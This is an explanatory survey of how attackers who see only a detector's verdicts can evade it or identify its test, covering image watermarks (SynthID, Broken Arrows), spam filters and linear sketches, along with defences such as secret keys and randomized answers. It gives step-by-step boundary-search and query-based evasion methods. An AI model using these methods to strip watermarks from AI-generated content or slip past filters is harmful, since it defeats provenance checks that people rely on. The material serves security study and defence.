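# Querying a detector whose test is hidden, and whether hiding the test provides security

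## What a detector can hide, and what an attacker can see

A detector sorts inputs into "flagged" and "not flagged". It computes a number from each input (the statistic) and flags the input when that number passes a fixed limit (the threshold). Spam filters, many malware scanners, and programs that check pictures for invisible watermarks work this way. Because some people want to evade these detectors, operators often keep some or all of the workings secret.

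An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts may still be able to evade it or work out what it tests for. Whether they can, and how much protection the secrecy adds, depends on what the attacker knows at the start and which part of the detector is secret, since some parts are much harder to keep secret than others.

### A statistic, a threshold and a boundary

Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to the pictures that its AI systems generate. Anyone can upload a picture to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it, as Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the company also launched a dedicated checking page, SynthID Detector, in 2025, tested it with journalists and is now opening it to everyone. The page also recognizes material from partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. The Gemini app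 replies in words and combines the watermark check with Gemini's own reasoning, so the reply reflects any score the detector computed only indirectly.

A detector computes a statistic g(x) from an input x and flags x when g(x) exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, works out how g(x) varies over ordinary inputs, and picks the value that g(x) exceeds for only that fraction of them. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026), which compares old and new image watermarks, allows a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

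A picture with a million pixels can be treated as a point in a space with at least a million dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where g(x) = τ, and the verdict changes when an input crosses it. Quiring, Arp and Rieck point out in *Forgotten Siblings* that an attacker faces the same geometry with a machine-learning classifier as with a watermark detector. A classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, while the designer of a watermark has more freedom, but in both cases an attacker who sees only verdicts has to move an input across the boundary while changing it as little as possible. Evidence from either field is therefore relevant to the other.

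Broken Arrows, an older watermark, is useful because its parts are easy to separate. Gesny and Giboulot describe its detector as running in three steps.

1. It applies a wavelet transform, which separates a picture into coarse and fine detail. This step is public.
2. It projects the result onto a small secret subspace, of 128 dimensions in their version.
3. It measures the angle between the projected picture and a secret vector in that subspace, and flags the picture if the angle is small enough.

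Embedding the watermark means pushing a picture into the cone around the secret vector. An unmarked picture points in what amounts to a random direction, and in 128 dimensions a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given vector. So the cone can be surprisingly wide. For a single cone and one false alarm in a million, their formula puts its edge about 65 degrees from the vector. (The full scheme uses fifty cones and needs slightly narrower ones.)

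### What the operator can keep secret

The operator of such a detector can withhold five things.

- The type of test, meaning which property the detector measures and how. For Broken Arrows this is an angle in a subspace of wavelet coefficients. For a spam filter it might be the words in the message, or something about the sender.
- The settings: the threshold, the number of dimensions, the weights of a trained neural network.
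- A key, which is a secret random value that the detector uses and that the operator can replace without redesigning anything. The secret vector and subspace of Broken Arrows play this role.
- The randomness of each verdict, if chance enters into it. Some detectors give arbitrary answers to inputs that lie near the boundary, for instance.
- The score, g(x) itself, which the operator can reduce to a yes or a no before anyone sees it.

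The score is the simplest of these to protect, because the operator can withhold it. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of access an attacker might have to a text watermark detector: no access, a yes-or-no answer, a p-value for the whole text (the probability that unmarked text would score as high), or a score for every token (a word or a piece of one). They observe that most providers still keep their detectors secret. They also find that the p-value reveals nearly as much as the token scores, because the change in the p-value when a token is added or removed approximates that token's score.

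An attacker can learn about a detector's settings from its verdicts. If the detector flags one of two nearly identical inputs but not the other, its decision boundary passes between them, and the position of that boundary depends on the settings. An operator can change a threshold quickly, but not by much, because the change also affects the false-alarm rate. Replacing a neural network's weights requires another training run.

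The type of test is the hardest part to replace, because changing it means designing a new test. It can also leak without any queries, through staff, partners or the operator's own publications. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), for example, outlines Google's image watermark. One neural network adds the mark after the picture is made, and a matching decoder finds it. The outline omits much about what the decoder responds to, so an attacker can know the type of test in more or less detail.

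A key looks much better on paper, with two qualifications. Some detectors have none. Gesny and Giboulot complain that the modern neural watermarks lack one, so that the trained network is itself the secret, and in their view publishing it compromises the watermark completely. The other qualification applies to watermarks in general. A new key protects new pictures, but the old ones carry the old mark, and Google counts over 20 billion pieces of content with SynthID in them. A spam filter has no such backlog. (A key also need not be secret as a whole: Milis and colleagues propose a watermark with two keys, one of which the provider releases.)

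How well a detector can hide its randomness depends largely on when the operator draws it. An attacker can't steal a random value beforehand if the detector draws a fresh one for each query, but could find a value that the operator draws once and keeps, just as they could find a key.

### Getting past a detector and finding out what it tests

An attacker who can submit inputs and see verdicts, but cannot look inside, has what the literature calls an oracle. Each submission is a query. An oracle may be a website that checks pictures, or a media player that refuses to play certain files. (Usage varies. Gesny and Giboulot keep the word for a stand-in that the attacker consults instead of the detector, and say "black box" for a detector that answers queries.)

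An attacker with an oracle can pursue two different aims. The first is evasion, where the attacker has an input x that the detector flags and wants the smallest change t such that g(x + t) ≤ τ. A spammer does this by dropping telltale words from a message. The second is to identify the test. Quiring and colleagues formalize a version of this in which the attacker constructs a substitute ĝ and tries to reduce to zero the share of inputs on which ĝ and the real detector disagree. A good substitute is more useful than one successful evasion because it works on any input. With a watermark, it also lets the attacker forge the mark onto pictures that never had it. Gowal and colleagues, writing as operators, list evasion, forgery, theft of the model and extraction of its secrets as separate threats, and they judge the importance of each by what is public or what an attacker could plausibly extract.

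Even a perfect substitute for a detector need not reveal the type of test. Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for the Broken Arrows detector by learning to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. The network's design includes no cones or secret vectors. Someone with only that network could predict the detector's verdicts without being able to say what it measures. "Identifying the test" therefore covers both copying the detector's behaviour and naming the property behind it, which requires more.

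An attacker may be able to evade a detector without knowing how its test works. Suppose a spammer deletes words one at a time and resubmits the message until it passes the filter. The spammer may still have no idea whether the filter counts words, weighs them or does something else. Watermark researchers have a more refined version, the sensitivity attack, which uses queries to find a point on the decision boundary and then measures how the boundary shifts under small changes to the input. Quiring and colleagues cite one, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which estimates the slope and curvature of the boundary around that point without prior knowledge of the detector's decision function. Such an attack relies on the detector's verdicts, which are still available when only the type of test is hidden. How many more queries the attacker needs without knowing the test, or how much more the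 image is damaged, is a separate question.

### What the attacker knows beforehand

The word "adaptive" causes some confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Adaptive querying means choosing each query based on earlier verdicts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack for it. The spammer with the vanishing words queries adaptively but knows nothing about the filter. Someone who reads a paper describing a detector, builds a private copy and practises on it is mounting an adaptive attack, even if they never query the real detector. An attacker can also do both, for instance by studying a published design and then querying the detector to find the key. Compressing a picture heavily, without using earlier verdicts or knowledge of the detector, is not adaptive in either sense.

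The usual scale for an attacker's knowledge comes from research on adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define these for image classifiers. Given a natural image x that the classifier puts in class l, an adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to x, usually in Euclidean distance between pixel values, but that the classifier puts in a different class. Researchers had proposed detectors that run alongside a classifier and flag such images, so an attacker has to fool both with the same image. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors and evaded all ten. They distinguished three attackers by how much each one knows.

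- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector, and attacks the classifier alone.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute in the same way on other data, attacks the substitute, and hopes that the result carries over. It often does, a property that researchers call transferability.
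- The perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

This list does not include an attacker who can query a detector but does not know its type. Such an attacker knows more than the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware that a detector exists, but less than the limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the detector's type. Ranking the attackers by access gives a different order, because Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker works from a substitute and does not rely on the real detector's answers. Knowledge and access are therefore separate scales, and a result about one does not translate directly into a result about the other.

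If a detector withstands attackers who know everything about it, it should also withstand attackers who know less. Failure against attackers with perfect knowledge doesn't show whether the detector would fail against someone who sees only its verdicts, and keeping the type of test secret might help in that case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) nevertheless insist that researchers should evaluate a defence against attackers who know how it works. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and they report that Carlini and Wagner regret having made that threat model seem respectable.

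### Why a key is an acceptable secret

This advice follows a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Another was that the keys must be easy to remember, communicate and change. In its modern form, given in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the rule is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas extends the rule to security systems of any kind, arguing that every secret is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

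Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to computers as the principle of open design. They argued that a specific key or password is easier to protect than a whole mechanism. If only the key is secret, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

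Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret, but the operator need not publish the design. Saltzer and Schroeder note in a footnote that some people, especially those accustomed to military security, would still keep the design secret because this makes breaking in harder and, above all, increases the risk of getting caught.

For machine learning, Carlini and colleagues turn the principle into two conditions on anything a defender wants to hide. It must be easily replaceable, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new secret if the old one gets out, and non-extractable, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it. Randomness that the system draws afresh for each input meets both conditions, provided that the defence still works when the attacker knows the distribution. A fixed random vector that the system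 adds to every output is extractable, because an attacker who knows what the output should be can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

A type of test is hard to replace, while a key is easy to replace, at least for new material. But an attacker may still be able to extract the key. Every verdict of a watermark detector depends on the key, so every query could reveal a little about it. Queries could also reveal the type of test, and how much an attacker can learn from them is partly a mathematical question.

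## What mathematics says about querying an unknown test

Hiding the type of test hinders identification much more than it hinders evasion. To evade a detector, an attacker has to find its decision boundary, which lies between any two inputs with opposite verdicts. Identifying the test also requires knowing which tests are possible, and the attacker can't learn that from verdicts alone.

### Searching for the boundary

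Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, state the evasion problem for images as

minimize ‖t‖² subject to g(y + t) ≤ η,

where y is the image that the detector flags, t is the attacker's change to it, η is the threshold, and ‖t‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Someone who knew the function g could attack this with ordinary calculus. The attacker sees only whether g(y + t) exceeds η.

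Quiring and colleagues cite *Public watermarks and resistance to tampering* (Cox and Linnartz, 1997) for an attack that works from such answers. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) introduced the later, more general attack of that name.

1. Choose a direction s, for instance a random pattern of pixel changes, and add larger and larger multiples of it to y until the detector stops flagging the result.
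2. Bisect: submit the point halfway between the last flagged image and the unflagged one, and keep the half whose ends still get different verdicts. When the interval is short enough, record D(s), the squared distance from y to the boundary along s.
3. Add a tiny amount δ to one component of s, which means one pixel, and bisect again. The change in D divided by δ is one component of the slope of D. Repeat for the other pixels.
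4. Move s a little way against the slope. Begin with a long step, and shorten it until the new direction reaches the boundary sooner than the old one did.
5. Stop if the image is good enough. Otherwise start again from the new direction.

Bisection does most of the work here. It turns a series of yes-or-no answers into a number, D(s), and standard methods can minimize a function whose values they can measure. It also works for a boundary of any shape, since there must be a crossing between two points with opposite verdicts. The attacker never needs a formula for g. ("Newton" refers to an optional refinement that also estimates the curvature of D. Comesaña and Pérez-González left it out to save computation.)

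A detector with a flat boundary shows why the steps lead somewhere useful. Suppose that g(y) = w · y, a weighted sum of the pixel values with secret weights w, and let m = w · y − η be the margin by which y exceeds the threshold. Moving one unit along s changes the sum by w · s. If that is negative, the attacker reaches the boundary after m/|w · s| units, so the squared distance is

D(s) = m²‖s‖² / (w · s)².

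This is smallest when s points exactly opposite to w. The slope of D at s is a positive multiple of s + kw, where k = ‖s‖²/|w · s|, so a step against the slope turns s towards −w. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a random s is almost perpendicular to w, so k is large and the term in w is much larger than the term in s. A single step of reasonable length then points almost exactly along −w. This gives the attacker the secret weights, up to a common factor, without assuming that the test uses weights.

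Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues report in *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice* that a second laboratory, in Siena, rewrote the attack from its pseudocode and ran it on four watermark detectors, using random sequences of 2,048 numbers in place of images. One detector correlated the signal with a secret pattern, another measured an angle, and a third, JANIS, had a polynomial boundary. The attack converged in one step on all four. For three of them, the change it needed was about as large as in the original experiments. The results for JANIS differed because the original run had also used the curvature.

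The type of test did matter in one place. The pseudocode supplied by the attack's designers began by scaling the signal towards zero until the watermark disappeared. This step never ended with the detector that measured an angle, because scaling a signal doesn't change its angle. An attacker who gets stuck like that can start from a random pattern instead, as Comesaña and Pérez-González did, so hiding the test only makes the attacker's first attempt fail.

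The attack also needs a detector that accepts any input and always gives the same answer for the same input, and a boundary smooth enough that a small change has a measurable effect. It can settle on a direction that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. The final image sits just across the boundary, so later processing can push it back. This happened to two of three contest images when a reviewer copied them out of the published PDF.

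### The price in queries

A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels. Suppose each bisection takes 14 queries, each of which halves the interval. That shrinks an interval 16 units long to just under 0.001, the tolerance in Comesaña and Pérez-González's pseudocode. One pass over all the pixels then takes 262,144 × 14 = 3,670,016 queries, or about six weeks at one query per second. The number of queries grows slowly with precision. Reaching the tolerance that Barni and colleagues list, a hundred-millionth, would take 31 halvings from the same start, which a little more than doubles the total.

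An attacker can save far more by measuring fewer directions. Suppose they measure only some components of the slope and set the rest to zero. The product of this partial slope with the true slope is the sum of the squares of the measured components. That sum is positive unless all of them happen to be zero, so a short enough step against the partial slope still brings the boundary closer. Measuring 4,096 components takes about 57,000 queries. On the three contest images, which Comesaña and Pérez-González attacked using a private copy of the detector, this many components already gave a PSNR above 40 dB. (PSNR measures in decibels how close an altered image is to the original, and higher means less damage.)

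Knowing something about the test helps the attacker choose which directions to measure. Many watermarks change only certain frequencies, and the contest watermark used 12 of the 64 frequency components in each block of 8 by 8 pixels. An attacker who knows or guesses this needs to measure only 49,152 directions instead of 262,144, which reduces a full pass to about 690,000 queries. Comesaña and Pérez-González also describe a variant by John Earl that searches along patterns scaled to what the eye notices. It needed slightly more than 1,500 detector calls, but the resulting pictures reached only 35 to 38 dB.

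In this example, hiding the type of test can multiply the number of queries an attacker needs by about five if they don't guess the frequencies. Hiding it makes very little difference when the boundary is flat, as it is for the simplest detectors of spread-spectrum watermarks, which correlate the image with a secret pattern. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) presents a non-iterative attack on this family of watermarks. An attacker who knows in advance that the boundary is flat can determine it from n suitable points in n dimensions. The blind attack measures n + 1 boundary points in its first pass, one for the starting direction and one for each nudge.

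### Telling tests apart

Suppose an attacker has a list of N equally likely tests and wants to know which one the detector uses. Each verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of verdicts, even if the attacker chooses each query in light of the earlier verdicts. The attacker can tell all the tests apart only if each produces a different sequence, so 2^q must be at least N, and q must be at least log₂ N. A list of 1,000 tests therefore requires at least ten queries, because nine can produce only 512 sequences.

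If each of the 1,000 tests could have any of 1,000 thresholds, there would be a million possibilities, but the minimum would rise only from ten queries to 20. To reach these minimums, the attacker has to find inputs that about half of the remaining tests would flag. If every available input separates just one test from all the others, the attacker may need 999 queries. If two tests agree on every input the attacker can submit, no number of queries will distinguish them.

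A bigger problem for the attacker is that the real test may not be on the list. After ten well-chosen queries, 1,000 of the 1,024 possible sequences of verdicts each match one of the listed tests. An unlisted test whose verdicts on those inputs were as good as random would therefore match some listed test about 98% of the time, and the attacker would confidently name the wrong one. Further queries would probably expose the mistake, by contradicting the chosen test's predictions, but they would not reveal the right answer. (Badly damaged images that still set off the detector can shorten the list, as contest entrants found.)

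Boundary search doesn't have this problem because it doesn't start from a list. An operator who invents a new kind of test can defeat an attacker who works by elimination, but the new test may give no protection against the five steps above. This is the main mathematical reason to treat evasion and identification separately.

### Learning every member of a family

An attacker can cope with an infinitely long list of candidate tests if the tests share a structure. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) study this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add the results and flag the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. They ask whether an attacker can find an unflagged input close to the one the attacker wants, using a polynomial number of queries, meaning one that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size and not exponentially.

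The attacker starts with one flagged and one unflagged input, knows what the features are, and can submit any combination of feature values. The penalty for an evasion is a weighted sum of the changes to the features. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker can learn the weights as follows.

1. Take the flagged input and change its features, one at a time, to match the unflagged input. At some point the verdict flips, and the feature that flipped it must have a weight other than zero.
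2. Bisect on that feature to get an input very close to the boundary, then move it one unit further away.
3. For each other feature, measure how far it has to move to flip the verdict. A feature with twice the weight has to move half as far.

This gives all the relative weights to any chosen accuracy, with a polynomial number of queries. The cheapest evasion then changes a single feature, the one with the most weight for its cost. (For images this would often fail, because one pixel can only get so bright. The theorem assumes features without such limits.)

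The result changes when each feature is either present or absent, as with words in a message. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is then NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Evasion is still feasible. If every change counts equally, the attacker can start from the unflagged message and keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through. They prove that this ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes, though the attacker may still not know which words the filter uses.

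No such guarantee can cover every possible test. Lowd and Meek give the example of a detector that passes only two inputs, one that the attacker already knows and another that would suit them much better. Testing other inputs doesn't help locate the better one, so the attacker can only guess, and the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Boundary search has the same weakness, because it finds an input that passes but can miss a much better one in a separate region of passing inputs.

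Lowd and Meek also tried the method on two spam filters, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could work with only 23,000 ordinary English words. The median attack took about 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the disguised messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more than the minimum.

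Those figures exclude runs in which the attacker found no word that changed the verdict, because features they weren't allowed to change had determined it. This happened in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second. This is some evidence that hiding the type of test can protect against evasion. If a filter relies on something the attacker doesn't think of changing, queries about other things won't help. Lowd and Meek thought an attacker could probably get past this by changing the subject line and a few other easily guessed features.

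### Evasion that leaves the test unknown

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends these results from flat boundaries to convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Half-spaces, balls and cones are convex, and so is any overlap between them. The extension requires only that either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a convex region. A single narrow cone like those in Broken Arrows would meet this condition, but the full scheme, which combines many cones, would not.

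When the flagged region is convex, the method measures cost by adding up the absolute changes to the features. The inputs within a given cost C of the attacker's preferred input form a diamond-shaped region. In D dimensions the diamond has 2D corners, and at each corner only one feature has changed. The attacker submits the corners. If the detector flags all of them, convexity means it also flags everything inside the diamond, so any evasion has a cost greater than C. If a corner gets through, the attacker has an evasion with a cost of exactly C. Either way, the attacker picks a new C between the highest cost ruled out and the lowest cost known to work, and repeats the process.

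If the attacker knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 1,000 and wants to come within 10% of it, seven rounds are enough. With 1,000 features, seven rounds take at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues describe a variant that saves some of these queries by mixing their order. They also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, here 1,000.

Learning the whole boundary of a convex region, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D. Nelson and colleagues cite this result to explain why they don't try to learn the whole boundary. Their attacker finds a nearly optimal evasion with relatively few queries, but learns very little about what the detector does elsewhere.

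How the attacker measures damage matters a great deal, though. If the flagged region is convex and the cost is Euclidean distance, which is what PSNR reflects, Nelson and colleagues show that near-optimal evasion can also take exponentially many queries. The attacker learns little about a ball, which has no corners, by checking the corners of a diamond. If the unflagged region is the convex one, they have a method that takes polynomially many queries for any convex cost. The exponential result is consistent with the results of the Blind Newton attack, because that attack isn't guaranteed to be near-optimal. But the attack's good performance on particular watermarks doesn't prove that it would do as well against detectors in general.

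The theorems' assumptions about features also limit how far they apply when the type of test is hidden. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them, which they say may not hold in every real setting. The choice of features is a large part of a detector's type, so hiding the type can hide much of what the attacker is assumed to know. An attacker on an image detector can still work directly with pixels, whatever the detector computes from them. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a spam filter that looks at the sender's history.

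### Secret measurements and arbitrary rules

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) allows the operator to hide more. A linear sketch reduces a long list of n numbers, x, to a shorter list of r numbers, Ax, by multiplying it by a matrix A. The operator answers each query by applying a rule f to Ax, and the attacker knows neither A nor f. The rule can be any function, even one that is impossible to compute in practice. The operator only has to perform an easy task, which is to answer 0 if the length of x as a vector is at most 1 and 1 if it is at least B, with either answer allowed in between.

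The attacker submits random vectors and keeps those that get the answer 1. The rule uses only the part of each vector that A measures, so a vector with an unusually large measured part looks longer than it is. The vectors that got a 1 therefore lean slightly, on average, towards the directions that A measures. The lean is too small to be useful in any single vector, but the attacker can stack many of them in a matrix and compute its top singular vector, which is roughly the direction they have most in common. This direction lies almost entirely within the space that A measures. Over at most r rounds, the attacker recovers nearly all of that space. They can then submit long vectors that A barely measures, which f can't reliably distinguish from short ones.

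The number of queries is polynomial in r and B. The attack works on every linear sketch unless r is almost as large as n, in which case the sketch hardly compresses anything. Hardt and Woodruff point out that cryptography can't protect the sketch, because the attack also runs in polynomial time. The secret matrix serves as a key, but an attacker can learn enough of it through queries to make the sketch fail. Earlier work avoided the problem by using a new matrix after each answer, which isn't always possible.

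Broken Arrows closely resembles the theorem's setting because it also depends on a linear projection onto a secret subspace. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the Broken Arrows detector measures an angle and is not guaranteed to distinguish long vectors from short ones.

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* uses vectors of arbitrary real numbers, but many actual inputs, including pixel values, are whole numbers. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) gives an attack on sketches of whole-number inputs that needs access only to the answers. The attack finds a proof that the sketch fails with probability 9/10, using a number of queries polynomial in r and the logarithm of n.

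*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen, 2026) establishes how many queries are enough to defeat the sketch when it returns an estimate of the length. If the attacker has to choose all the queries in advance, a sketch with k measurements can withstand a number of queries that grows exponentially with k. If the attacker can base each query on earlier answers, known defences based on privacy techniques withstand roughly k² queries, and Cohen proves that no defence can do much better. With 128 measurements, k² is 16,384, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The limit holds even if the operator knows the attack, has unlimited computing power and changes how the detector interprets the measurements after every query, provided that the matrix stays the same.

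### What a secret key can guarantee

Some detectors have proofs of security against queries. Their algorithms are public and only their keys are secret. The one-bit bound doesn't rule out such security. In principle, the verdicts on 128 well-chosen queries could single out a 128-bit key from the 2^128 possibilities, but working out which key fits them may take more computation than anyone can perform. The proofs therefore depend on the unproven assumption that certain computations are hard.

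Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev, in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2015), prove such a result for Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set of items. It accepts every member of the set but, because it saves memory, also wrongly accepts a small fraction of other items. In their model, the attacker chooses the set, then submits items, using earlier verdicts to choose later ones. The attacker wins by then naming a new item that the filter wrongly accepts. The defence scrambles every item with a secret key before passing it to an ordinary Bloom filter. If the scrambling is cryptographically sound, an attacker with realistic computing power and a polynomial number of queries wins with a probability at most negligibly higher than the filter's normal error rate.

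This guarantee covers only false alarms. If the filter holds a list of forbidden files, an attacker can almost certainly get one past it by changing a single bit, because the scrambled version of the altered file bears no relation to the scrambled original. Scrambling removes the slope that a boundary search would follow, but it also prevents the filter from recognizing slightly altered files.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), by Omar Alrabiah, Prabhanjan Ananth and colleagues, studies codes that produce strings that look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recognize these strings even after an attacker has changed a certain fraction of their bits. The paper compares the real system with an imaginary one, in which the encoder hands out truly random strings and the decoder accepts only strings within a fixed distance of one already handed out. Under the paper's cryptographic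 assumptions, no efficient attacker can tell the two systems apart, even with adaptive queries to both the encoder and the decoder.

In the imaginary system, the attacker could predict every verdict by comparing the query with the strings they had already received, so the real decoder's verdicts are almost useless to them. An attacker who changes enough bits will still evade detection, but they can't use queries to find a way that needs fewer changes, since the required number is public and no choice of bits is better than another. When the code serves as a watermark, the guarantee applies to the bits that the decoder reads from a picture or text. It doesn't cover how many of those bits a slight rotation or a paraphrase would change.

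Neither result carries over to detectors of natural properties, such as whether a message is spam or an image is an adversarial example. In a pseudorandom code, the operator generates the strings and can hide a random secret in each one. Spammers write their own messages, so there is no planted secret to detect. Naor and Yogev scramble the input, which works for a list of exact items. But a spam filter has to treat similar messages alike, including ones nobody has sent before, and scrambling would destroy the similarity it relies on. An operator can still put a key into such a detector, for example by using it to select which features to examine. But if the detector is accurate, its verdicts will still follow the natural property, and an attacker can learn about that property from queries without knowing the key.

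## Detectors that answer partly at random

Boundary search relies on the detector always giving the same answer to the same input. An operator can change this by making the verdict partly random, and researchers have long disagreed about whether this helps. Randomness makes a detector harder to map, but it also gives the attacker a reason to submit the same input again.

### Four ways to use chance

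Operators can put the randomness in different places, and each choice makes something different harder for the attacker.

- The operator can draw a random setting once and keep it secret, like the key of Broken Arrows. The attacker then can't build an exact copy of the detector and practise on it in private. But the answers are consistent, so queries can still reveal the boundary.
- The operator can add fresh noise to every query. The attacker then can't trust any single answer near the boundary. Far from the boundary, noise almost never changes the verdict.
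- The operator can keep several tests and pick one at random for each query. An input that the attacker has tailored to one test may fail the others, and the attacker doesn't know which test produced a given answer.
- The detector can compute its random numbers from the input and a secret key. Identical inputs then get identical verdicts, so the attacker learns nothing by repeating a query exactly.

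### What averaging costs

Suppose that a detector draws fresh randomness each time and flags a certain input with probability 1/2 + γ, where γ is a small positive number. The attacker wants to know which way the verdict leans, so they submit the input n times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, puts the chance of a wrong majority at no more than e^(−2nγ²). Setting this equal to a tolerable error δ and solving for n gives

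n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

For γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, n is about 920. This bound is conservative; a normal approximation gives about 540. Reducing the error probability δ from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples n, but halving γ to gain precision quadruples it.

This matters for bisection because each step brings the attacker closer to the boundary, where the lean is smaller. If noise affects the last four steps of the 14-step bisection in the 512 by 512 image example, with γ falling from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, those steps need about 14, 58, 230 and 920 repeats. The bisection then takes roughly 1,230 queries instead of 14, and measuring 4,096 components of the slope takes about five million instead of 57,000. At one query per second, that is about eight weeks instead of 16 hours.

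Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, apply the information-theoretic limit of one bit per verdict to public watermark detectors, and propose a method that reduces the leakage by orders of magnitude. Adding noise to the verdicts can reduce leakage on a similar scale. If a detector gives one verdict with 55% probability and the other with 45%, each verdict reveals at most 0.0072 bits (about 1/140 of a bit) about which one is more likely.

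Random answers also give ordinary users wrong verdicts. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) mentions a filter that deliberately gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. An attacker can repeat a query 26 times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong at most 1% of the time, while about one in five ordinary messages gets the wrong verdict. It makes more sense to concentrate the noise near the boundary, for instance by answering at random only when the statistic falls between two thresholds. Few ordinary inputs should land there, but a boundary search makes most of its queries there.

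### When identical queries get identical answers

Averaging over exact repeats fails if the detector derives its random numbers from the input, but the attacker can change the picture slightly each time instead. If the detector feeds the exact pixel values into a cryptographic function, altering one pixel by one brightness level produces completely new random numbers. A 512 by 512 picture has at least 262,144 such variants, all of which look the same to a person and have nearly the same statistic. Averaging over these variants takes about as many queries as averaging over repeats of one picture.

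The operator could instead derive the random numbers from a robust hash, a short summary that stays the same when a picture changes only slightly. *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2005) includes an image hash in the watermark key, so that pictures with different hashes get different keys. This is meant to stop attackers from averaging many pictures that carry the same watermark. If a detector took its noise from such a hash, near-copies of a picture would share one random draw, and averaging the detector's answers to them would reveal nothing about other draws. But the detector would be deterministic among those near-copies, so an attacker could search for its boundary there without noise. Making the hash more robust hinders averaging but makes this search easier.

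### Adding noise to a classifier's input

Most experiments on fresh noise use image classifiers that return a score for each class. The attacker changes an image slightly and observes how the scores change, which reveals more than a yes-or-no answer would. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, tested small random changes to the input as a defense against eight such attacks. They report that the noise neutralized most of the attacks and barely changed accuracy on ordinary images.

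Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that earlier work of this sort overestimated how much small noise helps the defender, because the attacker can use bigger nudges. In their analysis, the effect of the noise depends on the ratio α = ν/μ, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the attacker's nudge. An upper bound on the number of queries the attacker needs grows in proportion to (α + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, the bound is about six times higher when α = 1 and about 230 times higher when α = 10. When both ν and μ were 0.01, one common attack almost never failed. However, bigger nudges give the attacker a less accurate measurement of the slope. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to between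 23% and 26%.

However, the bound is only an upper limit on the number of queries that a particular method needs, and it doesn't rule out an attacker who needs far fewer. The paper's theorem about averaging, known as expectation over transformation, has the same limitation. It shows that an upper bound on the attacker's error stays above zero even with unlimited repeats, from which the paper infers that averaging has limited value. But a high upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself is high. The case for the defence therefore has to come from the experiments.

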